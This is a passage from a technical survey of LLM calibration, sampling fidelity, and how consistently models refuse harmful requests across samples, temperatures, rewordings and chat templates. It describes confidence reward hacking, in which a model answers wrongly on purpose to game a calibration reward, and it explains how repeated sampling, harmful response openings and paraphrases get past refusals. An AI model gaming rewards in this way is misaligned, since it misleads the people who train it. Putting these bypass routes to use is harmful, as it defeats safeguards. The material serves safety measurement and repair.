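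The weakness of temperature scaling is that it applies the same correction to every question. Suppose a model answers two-option questions in history and medicine, always with a confidence of 0.95, but is right 95% of the time in history and 70% in medicine. With equally many questions of each kind, a temperature of about 1.9 lowers every confidence to 0.825, which matches the overall accuracy. ECE over the whole set is then zero, but the model is still overconfident in medicine and is now underconfident in history, where it was calibrated before the correction.

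Temperature scaling also can't restore lost information. If nearly every decision token has a probability above 0.99, scaling lowers the model's confidence in right and wrong answers together. It doesn't help with a confidence level that the model has written out as text, either.

### Training for calibration and what it costs

Other repairs change the training objective. For token probabilities, *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward of c − p, where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the probability that the policy gave to the answer it sampled. Averaged over samples, the resulting policy gradient is

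Σ p(c − p)∇log p = Σ (c − p)∇p = −½ ∇Σ (p − c)²,

with each sum running over the possible answers. The last sum is the Brier score, a squared error that is lowest on average when probabilities match how often each answer is right. In the example with answers A and B, A's average reward is 0.6 − q and B's is q − 0.6. Both are zero at q = 0.6, so training settles there and not at 1.

Damani and colleagues added a similar term for stated confidence. If c is again 1 or 0 and s is the stated confidence, the reward is

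c − (s − c)².

If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when s = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The balance between the two terms affects whether a model can gain by answering wrongly on purpose. If the squared error counted double, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stated with 30% confidence, would earn −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this confidence reward hacking, shows that it can occur on practical datasets, and gives conditions on the reward that prevent it.

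Damani and colleagues' reward lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Accuracy was 62.1% with this reward and 63.0% with the ordinary one. A model with 63% accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would also have an ECE of 0.37. Calibration also improved on six datasets outside the training task, where average ECE was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training with the ordinary reward and 0.21 after training with the new one.

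Other groups found larger drops in accuracy when they tested this reward. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B reached 65.8% on science questions with the reward and 74.5% with ordinary GRPO. Ma and colleagues compared the reward with a GRPO model that also stated its confidence. Average maths accuracy was 56.5% with the reward and 57.4% with GRPO, but the gap was wider on one hard competition, at 32.8% and 40.0%.

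Ma and colleagues attribute such costs to a conflict between improving accuracy and improving calibration. If a model is overconfident but tends to be more confident when it is right, a training step that raises accuracy also raises confidence, and a step that lowers confidence also lowers accuracy. They therefore reward the reasoning tokens only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for calibration.

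Yaldiz and colleagues train the decision token towards certainty when the decision is right and towards an even split between the options when it is wrong. This target is too confident. If a decision between two options is right with probability p, the token probability that best fits this target is p + (1 − p)/2, or 0.94 at an accuracy of 88%. That six-point gap is close to the ECEs of 7.1% and 6.4% that remained on the two moderation tests with Qwen3-8B after training.

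The table compares each repair with the training method it modifies. The rows cover different tests and different kinds of confidence, so the table can't be used to rank the repairs.

| Repair and test | What it changes | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Reward for the whole response | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| Ma and colleagues, five maths tests | Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence | 57.4% → 60.8% | 0.372 → 0.128 |
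| Yaldiz and colleagues, CommonsenseQA | Target for the decision token | 83.8% → 82.4% | 0.148 → 0.106 |
| Zhang and colleagues, tool use | Confidence target in distillation | 67.6% → 70.6% | 0.321 → 0.228 |

Wang and colleagues' repair gives more weight to pairs of responses in which the wrong one is more likely. On the competition test where GRPO's ranking score was 0.54, the repaired method scored 0.79 with similar accuracy. The evidence suggests that calibration can improve without much loss of accuracy, but most of this evidence comes from tasks whose answers a program can check.

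A narrow distribution can also make poor calibration harder to fix. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that if a model nearly always writes the same few confidence values, reinforcement learning has little variety to explore. Its remedy is to fine-tune the model first on confidence targets from its own samples, which broadens the range of values it writes. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads confidence from the model without using written numbers, in a way that lets training adjust it directly. Broadening the distribution of answers can also improve calibration, as Soft Preference Learning did on multiple-choice questions.

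### Distributions that models can describe but not sample

For some requests, a model should vary its answers. If a researcher uses a model to simulate survey respondents and 70% of real people would say yes, about 70% of the model's answers should be yes. Always answering yes would be a mistake, even if the model estimates the true split accurately.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%. It chose A in all 200 calls at a temperature of 1. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave the right percentages. Across five such tasks, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.52 for the sampled answers and 0.03 for the descriptions. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability,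 so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap.

When the prompt states a distribution, describing it may take little more than copying. A test on 100 opinion questions was harder because the model had to supply the distribution itself. The distance from real survey results was 0.22 when the model described the public's answers and 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people.

Post-training seems to widen the gap between sampled answers and the target. In the OLMo-2 family, the average distance grew from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't guarantee that samples match the target, even though it kept calibration error low in Yaldiz and colleagues' experiment. If the fine-tuning examples show one preferred answer per prompt, the model learns a narrow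 distribution.

A higher temperature can't easily undo this. On some tasks, the scores of GPT-4o's top two answers differed by 14, and turning that gap into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the interface allowed at most 2. It worked better to make up for the missing variation within each prompt by varying the prompts themselves. Changing the order of the options, the wording and the position of the persona cut the distance on the opinion questions from 0.46 to 0.36.

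In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) found a starker case in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Told that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. It could usually name the type of distribution and its parameters, but the probabilities it wrote out for the outcomes were as wrong as its samples, so asking a small model to describe a distribution may not help.

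Choosing the best temperature separately for each target removed only 19% of the excess error, meaning the error beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance. Arabi and colleagues therefore trained the model with GRPO, giving each sampled outcome the reward

2 × (target probability − share of the other samples with the same outcome).

If an outcome should appear 30% of the time but makes up half of the other samples, its reward is −0.4. An outcome that appears too rarely gets a positive reward. This reward has the same form as the c − p reward, but uses a target distribution instead of a single right answer.

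Training with the new reward lowered the median excess error from 0.589 to 0.376 on five types of distribution that were absent from training, while scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following barely changed. Supervised training on the target probabilities lowered the error to 0.406 but cut the instruction-following score from 51% to 28%. Training with the new reward on opinion questions and draws from an urn removed 80–92% of the excess error on new prompts of the same kinds, but lowered the general-knowledge score by 2.1 points.

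## Consistency of refusals across repeated samples

A model should refuse a dangerous request every time it receives one, even though varied answers are desirable in other tasks, such as simulating survey respondents. Developers often test this by sending each harmful request once and counting the refusals. This gives a fair estimate of the average refusal rate but doesn't show whether the model would refuse the same request again.

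### Refusal rate, agreement and the chance of one compliance

Suppose a model complies with a request with probability q on each sample. Its refusal rate on that request is 1 − q, and two samples agree on whether to refuse with probability q² + (1 − q)². The chance that at least one of k independent samples complies is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

Repeated attempts matter because someone who wants a harmful answer needs the model to comply only once. If the model complies with probability q on each independent sample, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k samples reaches 50% at about k = 0.69/q when q is small. For a request that the model answers once in 1,000 samples on average, that is about 693 samples.

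The three quantities can diverge across a test set. The table describes three invented models that each comply in 1% of all samples. The last two columns give the share of requests with at least one compliant sample.

| Where the model complies | Average refusal | Agreement | 10 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every request, 1% of the time | 99% | 98.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| On a tenth of requests, 10% of the time | 99% | 98.2% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
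| On a hundredth of requests, every time | 99% | 100% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A test with one sample per request can't distinguish these models. The first does not reliably answer any request, but if sampled enough times it would answer most of the requests it had refused. The last has perfect refusal consistency, yet it answers one in a hundred harmful requests every time.

### How often refusal decisions change

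Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the responses to 18–28% of prompts did not all receive the same label.

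Larsen's stability index is the share of a prompt's samples that received the most common label. If 14 of a prompt's 20 samples are refusals, four are partial answers and two are full answers, the index is 0.7. When computed over five samples at the same temperature, the average index fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1, and the share of prompts with mixed labels rose from 7.8% to 19.4%. Sharpening therefore made these models' decisions more repeatable.

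The share of prompts with mixed labels depends heavily on the number of samples per prompt. If 2% of a prompt's responses get a different label from the rest, five samples will include at least one of them about 10% of the time, and 20 samples about 33% of the time. The share also depends on how partial compliance is labelled. Across the four models, 24.9% of prompts had mixed labels, but only 11.4% did when partial compliance counted as refusal. More than half of the prompts with mixed labels therefore never produced a fully compliant response.

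Responses to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. These requests had an average index of 0.568, and 89.3% of them scored below 0.8, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so these categories are rough. The pattern suggests that models are least consistent when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. The headline figure is therefore less informative about the most dangerous requests than it seems.

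Some of the changes came from the judge rather than the models' responses. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to only 17.6% of prompts, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware. The judge gave mixed labels on nine of those 154 prompts, so its inconsistency accounts for at least nine of Qwen's 81 changes at temperature 0. For Llama 3.1, the judge gave mixed labels on only one of the 643 prompts with identical responses. Larsen ran the judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed.

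Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that a higher temperature may make the text less coherent, so that it fails to help with the request. Another possible reason is that models more often refuse prompts they usually answer when the temperature is higher. The published averages are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Larsen also estimated how many samples it would take to get a fully compliant response from each of the 454 combinations of prompt and model that had produced at least one. The median was two, which means that about half of these combinations complied at least half the time. Larsen nonetheless takes it as a sign of danger even for prompts that models usually refuse. Twenty samples would miss most prompts with a compliance rate of, say, one in 1,000.

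### Keeping greedy refusals at high temperature

Users who raise the temperature to get more varied stories or ideas may still want the model to refuse when it should. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured how often refusals persisted at higher temperatures in seven models, using 2,650 prompts, about half of which the models should refuse. They recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then drew ten samples for each refused prompt at higher temperatures. At temperature 2, on average 91.9% of these samples were still coherent refusals.

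Their remedy works in four steps:

1. The model begins a response with greedy decoding.
2. After each token, a program compares the text with a list of known refusal openings, such as "I'm sorry".
3. If the text stops matching, the program discards it and samples a new response from the original prompt at the high temperature.
4. If the text still matches when the response ends, the program returns the greedy refusal.

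Because the program discards the greedy text, responses to prompts that fail the check have exactly the same distribution as under ordinary high-temperature sampling. The check added only 2.2–4.3% to the median response time for prompts that the models answered, because most answers depart from a refusal opening within a few tokens. Generating a full greedy response first nearly doubled the median time.

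The method raised the share of preserved refusals at temperature 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%. The next table shows the percentage of prompts refused under greedy decoding that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples.

| Model | Direct, T = 1 | Direct, T = 2 | Gated, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2 | 25.1 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9 | 20.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2 | 28.4 | 6.3 |
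| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5 | 20.3 | 4.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9 | 38.2 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8 | 14.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 15.6 | 2.0 |

The share of prompts with at least one non-refusal in ten samples ranged from 14.5% to 38.2%. If the lost refusals (8.1%) had all been coherent answers spread evenly over the prompts, that share would have been about 57%. Some lost refusals were gibberish, which this table doesn't count, but the gap also suggests that failures cluster on certain prompts.

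The remaining failures of the gated method come mainly from refusals whose openings are not on the list. With Qwen2.5, the program missed 20% of greedy refusals, and about a fifth of the samples it then drew were not refusals. With Llama, it missed only 2.5%, but 40% of the resulting samples were not refusals.

All these tests used truncation to discard unlikely tokens. Under Llama's default truncation, almost every response at temperature 2 was degenerate, so Howard and colleagues used a different method for it. Their three judge models matched the majority of three human annotators on 45 of 50 responses. In all five disagreements, the judges labelled the response a refusal and most of the annotators did not, so the preservation figures may be slightly too high.

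Refusal-gated decoding sharpens a policy only where its most likely behaviour seems to be refusal. In the earlier example, where a model refused one prompt 90% of the time and another 40% of the time, it would raise the first rate to 100% and leave the second unchanged. It therefore can't correct a model that answers a harmful request under greedy decoding, and it preserves mistaken refusals as well as correct ones.

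The same model can look very different on Larsen's measure and on Howard and colleagues'. Larsen counts any change of label on a harmful prompt, including a change from compliance to refusal. Howard and colleagues start from prompts that the model refuses under greedy decoding, some of them harmless, and count only departures from refusal. A model that always complied would be perfectly stable by Larsen's measure, but the other measure wouldn't apply to it because it would have no refusals. At temperature 1, Llama-3.1-8B gave mixed labels across five samples on 23.6% of Larsen's prompts, but gave at least one non-refusal in ten samples on only 3.2% of the prompts it had greedily refused in Howard and colleagues' study. The prompts and labels also differed, so the gap doesn't mean that either figure is wrong.

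### Is a model safer at a low temperature?

Larsen recommends lower temperatures when safety is critical. The best evidence for this comes from prompts that a model usually refuses, where sharpening makes compliance even rarer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compares one greedy response with 10,000 samples at temperature 1 for each of 313 plainly harmful queries, across five models. The table shows the percentage of queries with at least one harmful response.

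| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Testing Llama-3.1-8B with greedy decoding would find about five harmful responses and miss the failures on more than 200 other queries. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B initially gave harmful responses to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after 1,000 samples per query.

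Judge errors could inflate the right-hand column. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, a model that never failed would still appear to fail on 63% of queries. The Olmo result suggests the error rate was lower, at least for that model. Even if every harmful response recorded for Olmo were a false alarm, an evenly spread error rate of about one in 50,000 would explain its 17.9%.

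The table also doesn't show that the average response is more harmful at temperature 1. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) measured average failure rates for four models on about 90 prompts at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. The rates for GPT-4o, Gemma 3N and Qwen 2.5 barely changed, while GPT-OSS 20B's rate fell from about 8% to 3% as the temperature rose.

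Most of that fall must have come from less gibberish, which Broadwater counted as a failure. At temperature 0, gibberish made up 6.1% of GPT-OSS's responses, while harmful responses and failures to refuse made up only 1.7%. The fall therefore doesn't mean that GPT-OSS became better at refusing. In a separate test on other prompts, Gemma's failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1, again a modest change.

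A low temperature therefore gives limited protection, because it makes a model's usual behaviour more consistent even when that behaviour is to comply with a request it should refuse. Llama-3.2-1B gave harmful greedy responses to about one query in six, and greedy decoding would reproduce most of them every time.

Low temperature also makes mistaken refusals more persistent. If a model refuses a harmless medical question 60% of the time at temperature 1, someone who asks three times has a 78% chance of getting an answer. With greedy decoding, they would never get one.

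Howard and colleagues showed that more refusals can mean worse decisions. They tried a looser check that continued testing for a refusal when the greedy token didn't match one but likely alternatives did. On one test with Llama at temperature 2, both the standard and looser checks preserved every greedy refusal. But the share of prompts that the model handled correctly, by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, fell from 89.4% with the standard check to 84.0% with the looser one. On another test, it rose from 83.8% to 85.3%.

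### Estimating rare failures from few samples

If n samples of a request contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This bound comes from solving (1 − q)^n = 0.05, where q is the largest failure rate that would produce no failures in n samples at least 5% of the time. A hundred samples without a failure rule out rates above about 3%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such samples.

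Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model fails. Angell and colleagues drew responses from an altered version of the model that failed more often. To correct for the higher failure rate, they weighted each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10–20 times fewer samples, and the method could estimate risks of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights.

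The altered model also has to fail in the same ways as the original. If the original has two equally common kinds of failure and the altered version almost never produces one of them, the estimate will usually be about half the true rate. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well various methods reproduce a model's rare responses, using behaviours with probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in ten. No method reproduced them faithfully with little compute. Writing instructions for the model took little compute but gave unrepresentative examples, and training on real examples caught up only after about a million model runs. The researchers used a small model and simple behaviours, such as swearing, and expect more complex cases to be at least as difficult.

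Searching for failures directly doesn't solve this problem because finding a failure doesn't show how likely it is, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out.

A developer also needs to know how failures add up over many different requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the aggregate risk of sending n queries once each as

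1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where pᵢ is the chance that query i produces the behaviour. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance, the aggregate risk is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

The riskiest queries often contribute much of the total, and a small test will probably miss them. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the riskiest queries in the test. Let Q(n) be the probability exceeded by only the riskiest 1/n of queries. They found that −log(−log Q(n)) rises roughly linearly with log n, as extreme value theory predicts under fairly general conditions. They fit a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger n.

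When misuse risks for 90,000 queries were forecast from tests of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to certify a precise safety limit. The method relies on ten points, which can easily mislead, and assumes that future queries resemble the test queries. People who deliberately adapt their requests would break that assumption.

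To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful text as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful response. Angell and colleagues' estimates can replace this stand-in. They split 7,725 reworded queries into two groups and predicted the worst risks in the larger group with good accuracy from the risks in the smaller one.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) instead uses greedy decoding, so its failure probabilities depend only on which prompt the model receives. Its tests cover overlong and repetitive responses, not refusals. A model with a low failure rate by this method could still produce rare failures on every prompt when sampled at temperature 1.

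### How many samples a safety test needs

Larsen measured how often the majority label from a few samples matched the majority label from all five, using Llama 3.1 8B.

| Temperature | One sample per prompt | Three samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Larsen recommends one sample per prompt for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at high ones. These numbers are somewhat optimistic because each smaller set of samples is compared with a larger set that includes it. The majority label is also the wrong target for detecting rare failures. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, the majority label is refusal, so a test that catches a compliance counts as wrong.

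Broadwater instead drew fewer samples at higher temperatures, with 100 per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8, reasoning that failures are more common at higher temperatures and so easier to find. The two schedules serve different aims. Identifying the majority decision takes more samples when the model is close to evenly split, whereas estimating a failure rate to within a given percentage of its value takes fewer samples when failures are common. In Broadwater's results, however, failure rates hardly rose with temperature in any of the four models, which undercuts the reason for drawing fewer samples at higher temperatures.

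Broadwater found that estimates of the failure rate settled after about 20–50 samples per prompt. This is enough for failure rates of several percent, but 50 samples without a failure can't rule out a rate of 6% on an individual prompt. The definition of failure can matter more than the number of samples. Per 100,000 responses at temperature 0, Gemma would give about 5,400 harmful responses and GPT-OSS about 1,300, or about four to one. If failures to refuse are also counted, the totals are about 19,500 and 1,700, or about eleven to one.

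How to divide a fixed budget depends on what the developer wants to know. Suppose a test has N responses in total, with n samples for each prompt. If B is the variance in failure rates between prompts and W the average variance between samples of one prompt, the variance of the estimated average failure rate is

(nB + W)/N.

For a fixed total number of samples, the variance of the estimated average refusal rate is smallest when each prompt is sampled once, so a developer who wants only the average should test as many different prompts as possible. Measuring refusal consistency takes at least two samples per prompt, and if a prompt produces a failure with probability q, a 95% chance of seeing one takes about 3/q samples. A developer could therefore test many prompts once or twice, then use the remaining samples on those where a single failure would do the most harm. The tests should use the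 same temperature as the deployed model, since greedy decoding can miss failures that appear at temperature 1.

Developers should also apply the formula 1 − (1 − q)^k to each prompt and then average the results. Applying it to the average compliance rate of 1% would predict that each of the three invented models complies with 63% of requests at least once in 100 samples, but the true figures for the second and third are 10% and 1%.

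## Whether aligned behaviour holds across different inputs

Even if a model refuses a request in all of 100 samples, a developer has no direct evidence that it would refuse a reworded version, because all the samples answer the same prompt.

Suppose three models each receive ten wordings of one harmful request.

| Model | Refusal, wordings 1–5 | Refusal, wordings 6–10 | Average entropy within a wording | Entropy of all decisions pooled |
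|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| B | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 bit |
| C | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Models B and C both have zero entropy on every wording, so within-prompt entropy can't distinguish them, however many samples the developer draws. Only C is reliable, because B's decision changes with the wording. The pooled entropy equals the average within-wording entropy plus the mutual information between wording and decision, which measures how much the wording reveals about what the model will do. This mutual information is 1 bit for B and zero for the other two models.

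Testing reworded prompts alone isn't enough either. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) measures consistency by the entropy of a model's answers across ten paraphrases, so seven answers of A, two of B and one of C give 1.16 bits. Because it draws only one answer per paraphrase, models A and B above would look much the same. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates variation due to random sampling from variation due to wording by sampling one wording with ten random seeds and then running 30 wordings at temperature 0. But a model that, when sampled, refuses one wording 51% of the time and another 49% of the time would appear to reverse its decision at temperature 0.

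The safest way to test whether refusals hold across wordings is to draw several samples per wording at the temperature users will get, then account for sampling noise. With m samples per wording, the variance of the observed refusal rates exceeds the true variance between wordings by the average of p(1 − p)/m, where p is the probability of refusal for a given wording. Five samples per wording from model A would give refusal rates with a standard deviation of 0.22, even though wording has no effect on model A's probability of refusal.

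### How much wording matters in practice

In Ibrahim and Zaki's test of requests for local services, one wording was never refused, while others were refused most of the time. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) looked for such contradictions in about 10,000 mostly harmless prompts, made up of five paraphrases each of 2,000 originals. At temperature 0, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused 4.7% of the prompts. By the paper's measure, 40.9% of Mistral's refusals severely contradicted its treatment of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

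That contrast is hard to interpret because the score can miss the clearest contradictions. It compares each refused prompt with the five most similar accepted ones, and it rises as the model's token representations and perplexities for the two prompts diverge. Two almost identical prompts with opposite decisions would therefore score close to zero. Counting the paraphrase groups in which the model accepted some prompts and refused others would be more informative.

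Other studies find more stability. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) gave two Llama 3 models moral dilemmas in 14 languages, and their answers to pairs of paraphrases agreed 81% of the time. The larger model was more consistent. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same yes-or-no answer to nearly every rephrasing of a question, while Llama 3.1's answers were split more evenly between yes and no.

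*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 paraphrased dilemmas, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first, and found no reliable shift in the models' choices. This is good evidence that paraphrasing didn't bias the averages, but weaker evidence about individual prompts, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of variation in four frontier models. The models chose between a guaranteed 5 to 15 points and a gamble with an even chance of 20 points or nothing. The researchers ran each choice 50 times and estimated the guaranteed amount at which a model was indifferent between the two options. The table shows how much that estimate varied, in points. The first column is a standard deviation, and the others are ranges.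 The ranges for rewritten prompts and added details leave out the most scattered fifth of the variants.

| Model | Same prompt | Rewritten prompt | Irrelevant detail added | Options reordered | Offers shown together or separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 0.907 | 0.950 | 1.459 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
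| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, because its numbers were the largest and larger numbers mean less stability. The paper's text mistakenly calls it the most stable. Some of its apparent sensitivity to wording may be noise. If repeated estimates have a standard deviation of 0.312, the middle 80% of them would span about 0.8 points even if wording had no effect. The effects of order and presentation are too large to dismiss as noise.

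Here the models that answered consistently on one prompt also answered consistently across prompts. Mikaelson and colleagues argue convincingly that this is because newer models tend to calculate and choose the option with the highest expected value. This rule doesn't depend on wording, so it produces both kinds of stability, and neither has to cause the other. It can also leave out things that matter, as when GPT-5.6 Sol treated the scenarios as numerical gambles and was surprisingly insensitive to their legal and moral constraints.

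### The branching factor

Alignment training makes responses to a single prompt much more predictable. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step:

B = exp(H/N),

where H is the entropy of the whole response in nats and N is its length in tokens. A ten-token response with a branching factor of 2 has as much uncertainty as a choice among 1,024 equally likely texts. With a factor of 1.2, the equivalent is about six texts.

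The branching factor was estimated from 50 samples per prompt at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, mainly for Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Aligned models had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models. At the opening positions, the factor could fall from about 12 to 1.2. With only two possible tokens, a factor of 1.2 would mean that the model chose one of them about 95% of the time.

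The factor also tends to fall as a response gets longer, in both base and aligned models, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens, the factor jumped and then fell again. It also rose when the model received unexpected news partway through a task, such as an event that spoiled its plan, though it rose less in heavily aligned models. A model with low entropy on familiar prompts may therefore have higher entropy on unfamiliar ones.

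One hypothesis is that alignment training mostly steers a model towards stylistic openings, such as "Sure", that lead to a narrow range of continuations the base model could already produce. To test this, researchers had the base version of Llama-3-70B write responses, with a small aligned model supplying a single word whenever the base model was unsure. Most of these words came early, and the branching factor fell quickly afterwards. A few words are evidently enough to narrow a base model's output, though the experiment doesn't rule out other effects of alignment training.

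The training stage that narrows the output distribution most also varies between models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor by 42.3% and preference training cut it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, supervised fine-tuning cut it by 14.9% and preference training by 25.6%.

The branching factor measures the spread of outputs within each prompt, then averages over prompts. A model that always opens with "Sure" for one wording of a request and "I cannot" for another would have a branching factor near 1 on both. If the opening determines how the response continues, a rewording that changes the opening could also change the rest of the response.

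### Safety training in the first few tokens

Whether a model refuses seems to depend on how its answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made unaligned base models begin their answers with a refusal phrase, the Llama model's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and the Gemma model's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%.

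They also compared aligned and base models token by token on harmful answers. The KL divergence between them was large for the first few tokens and small after that, so the aligned models were likely to continue a response that had begun harmfully. Their rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the harmful opening got longer.

Qi and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning rarely corrects this because a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful beginnings it would need to learn from. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds an explanation for supervised training on complete refusals. The model learns little from later refusal tokens because the earlier ones make them so predictable. Training raises a correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a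 base model gives the first refusal token a probability of 0.01 and, once the refusal has begun, gives each later token 0.9, then 1 − p is 0.99 for the first token and 0.1 for each of the others.

More recent work supports the finding but limits its scope. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety alignment of current models as shallow. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into a response and read the model's internal state there. The paper reports that this state separates harmful from harmless responses more clearly as the response goes on, so the model can apparently represent the harm and still continue the text. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence fits the shallow account in selected models but doesn't establish that post-training changes only style.

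Several repairs extend the change further into the response:

- Qi and colleagues trained on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. This often made models more robust.
- *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response. Training in stages raised the average reduction at tokens 20–100 from 3.3 to 9.0. With natural logarithms, that is a change from about 27 times less likely to about 8,100 times.
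- *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety. Its divergence from the base model stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general ones.
- *ShallowDefend* has the model write an assessment before it decides, which spreads the change over the assessment instead of a refusal phrase.

All of these extend the change further into a response. A model could still resist at every token when a prompt is worded one way but at none when it is reworded, so depth should be tested separately on reworded prompts.

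### Restoring refusals across templates

A chat template is part of a model's input, and changing it can undo a refusal. In Budathoki and colleagues' work, harmless distillation through the chat template weakened the student models' refusals. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, studied how to repair a model when the developer doesn't know which template the damage came through.

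They fine-tuned three models on a specialised task, such as writing database queries, mixed with 1,500 harmful examples. To repair the damaged model, they train a copy of it, the student, against two fixed teachers. On harmful prompts, the student learns to match the original aligned model's token probabilities. On task prompts, it learns to match those of the damaged model, which has the specialised skill. Despite the method's name, the published algorithm computes the loss on stored examples, not on text the student generates. The loss is forward KL over the teacher's most likely tokens.

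When the damage and the repair both used the chat template, the repair reduced Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful answers from 62.1% to 2.4%, and the model's accuracy on database queries rose from 61.1% to 62.6%. The rate of harmful answers fell from 61.6% to 7.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 63.3% to 5.3% for Gemma-2-9B. The next table shows results for the repaired Llama model under other templates, alongside the original model that served as its safety teacher.

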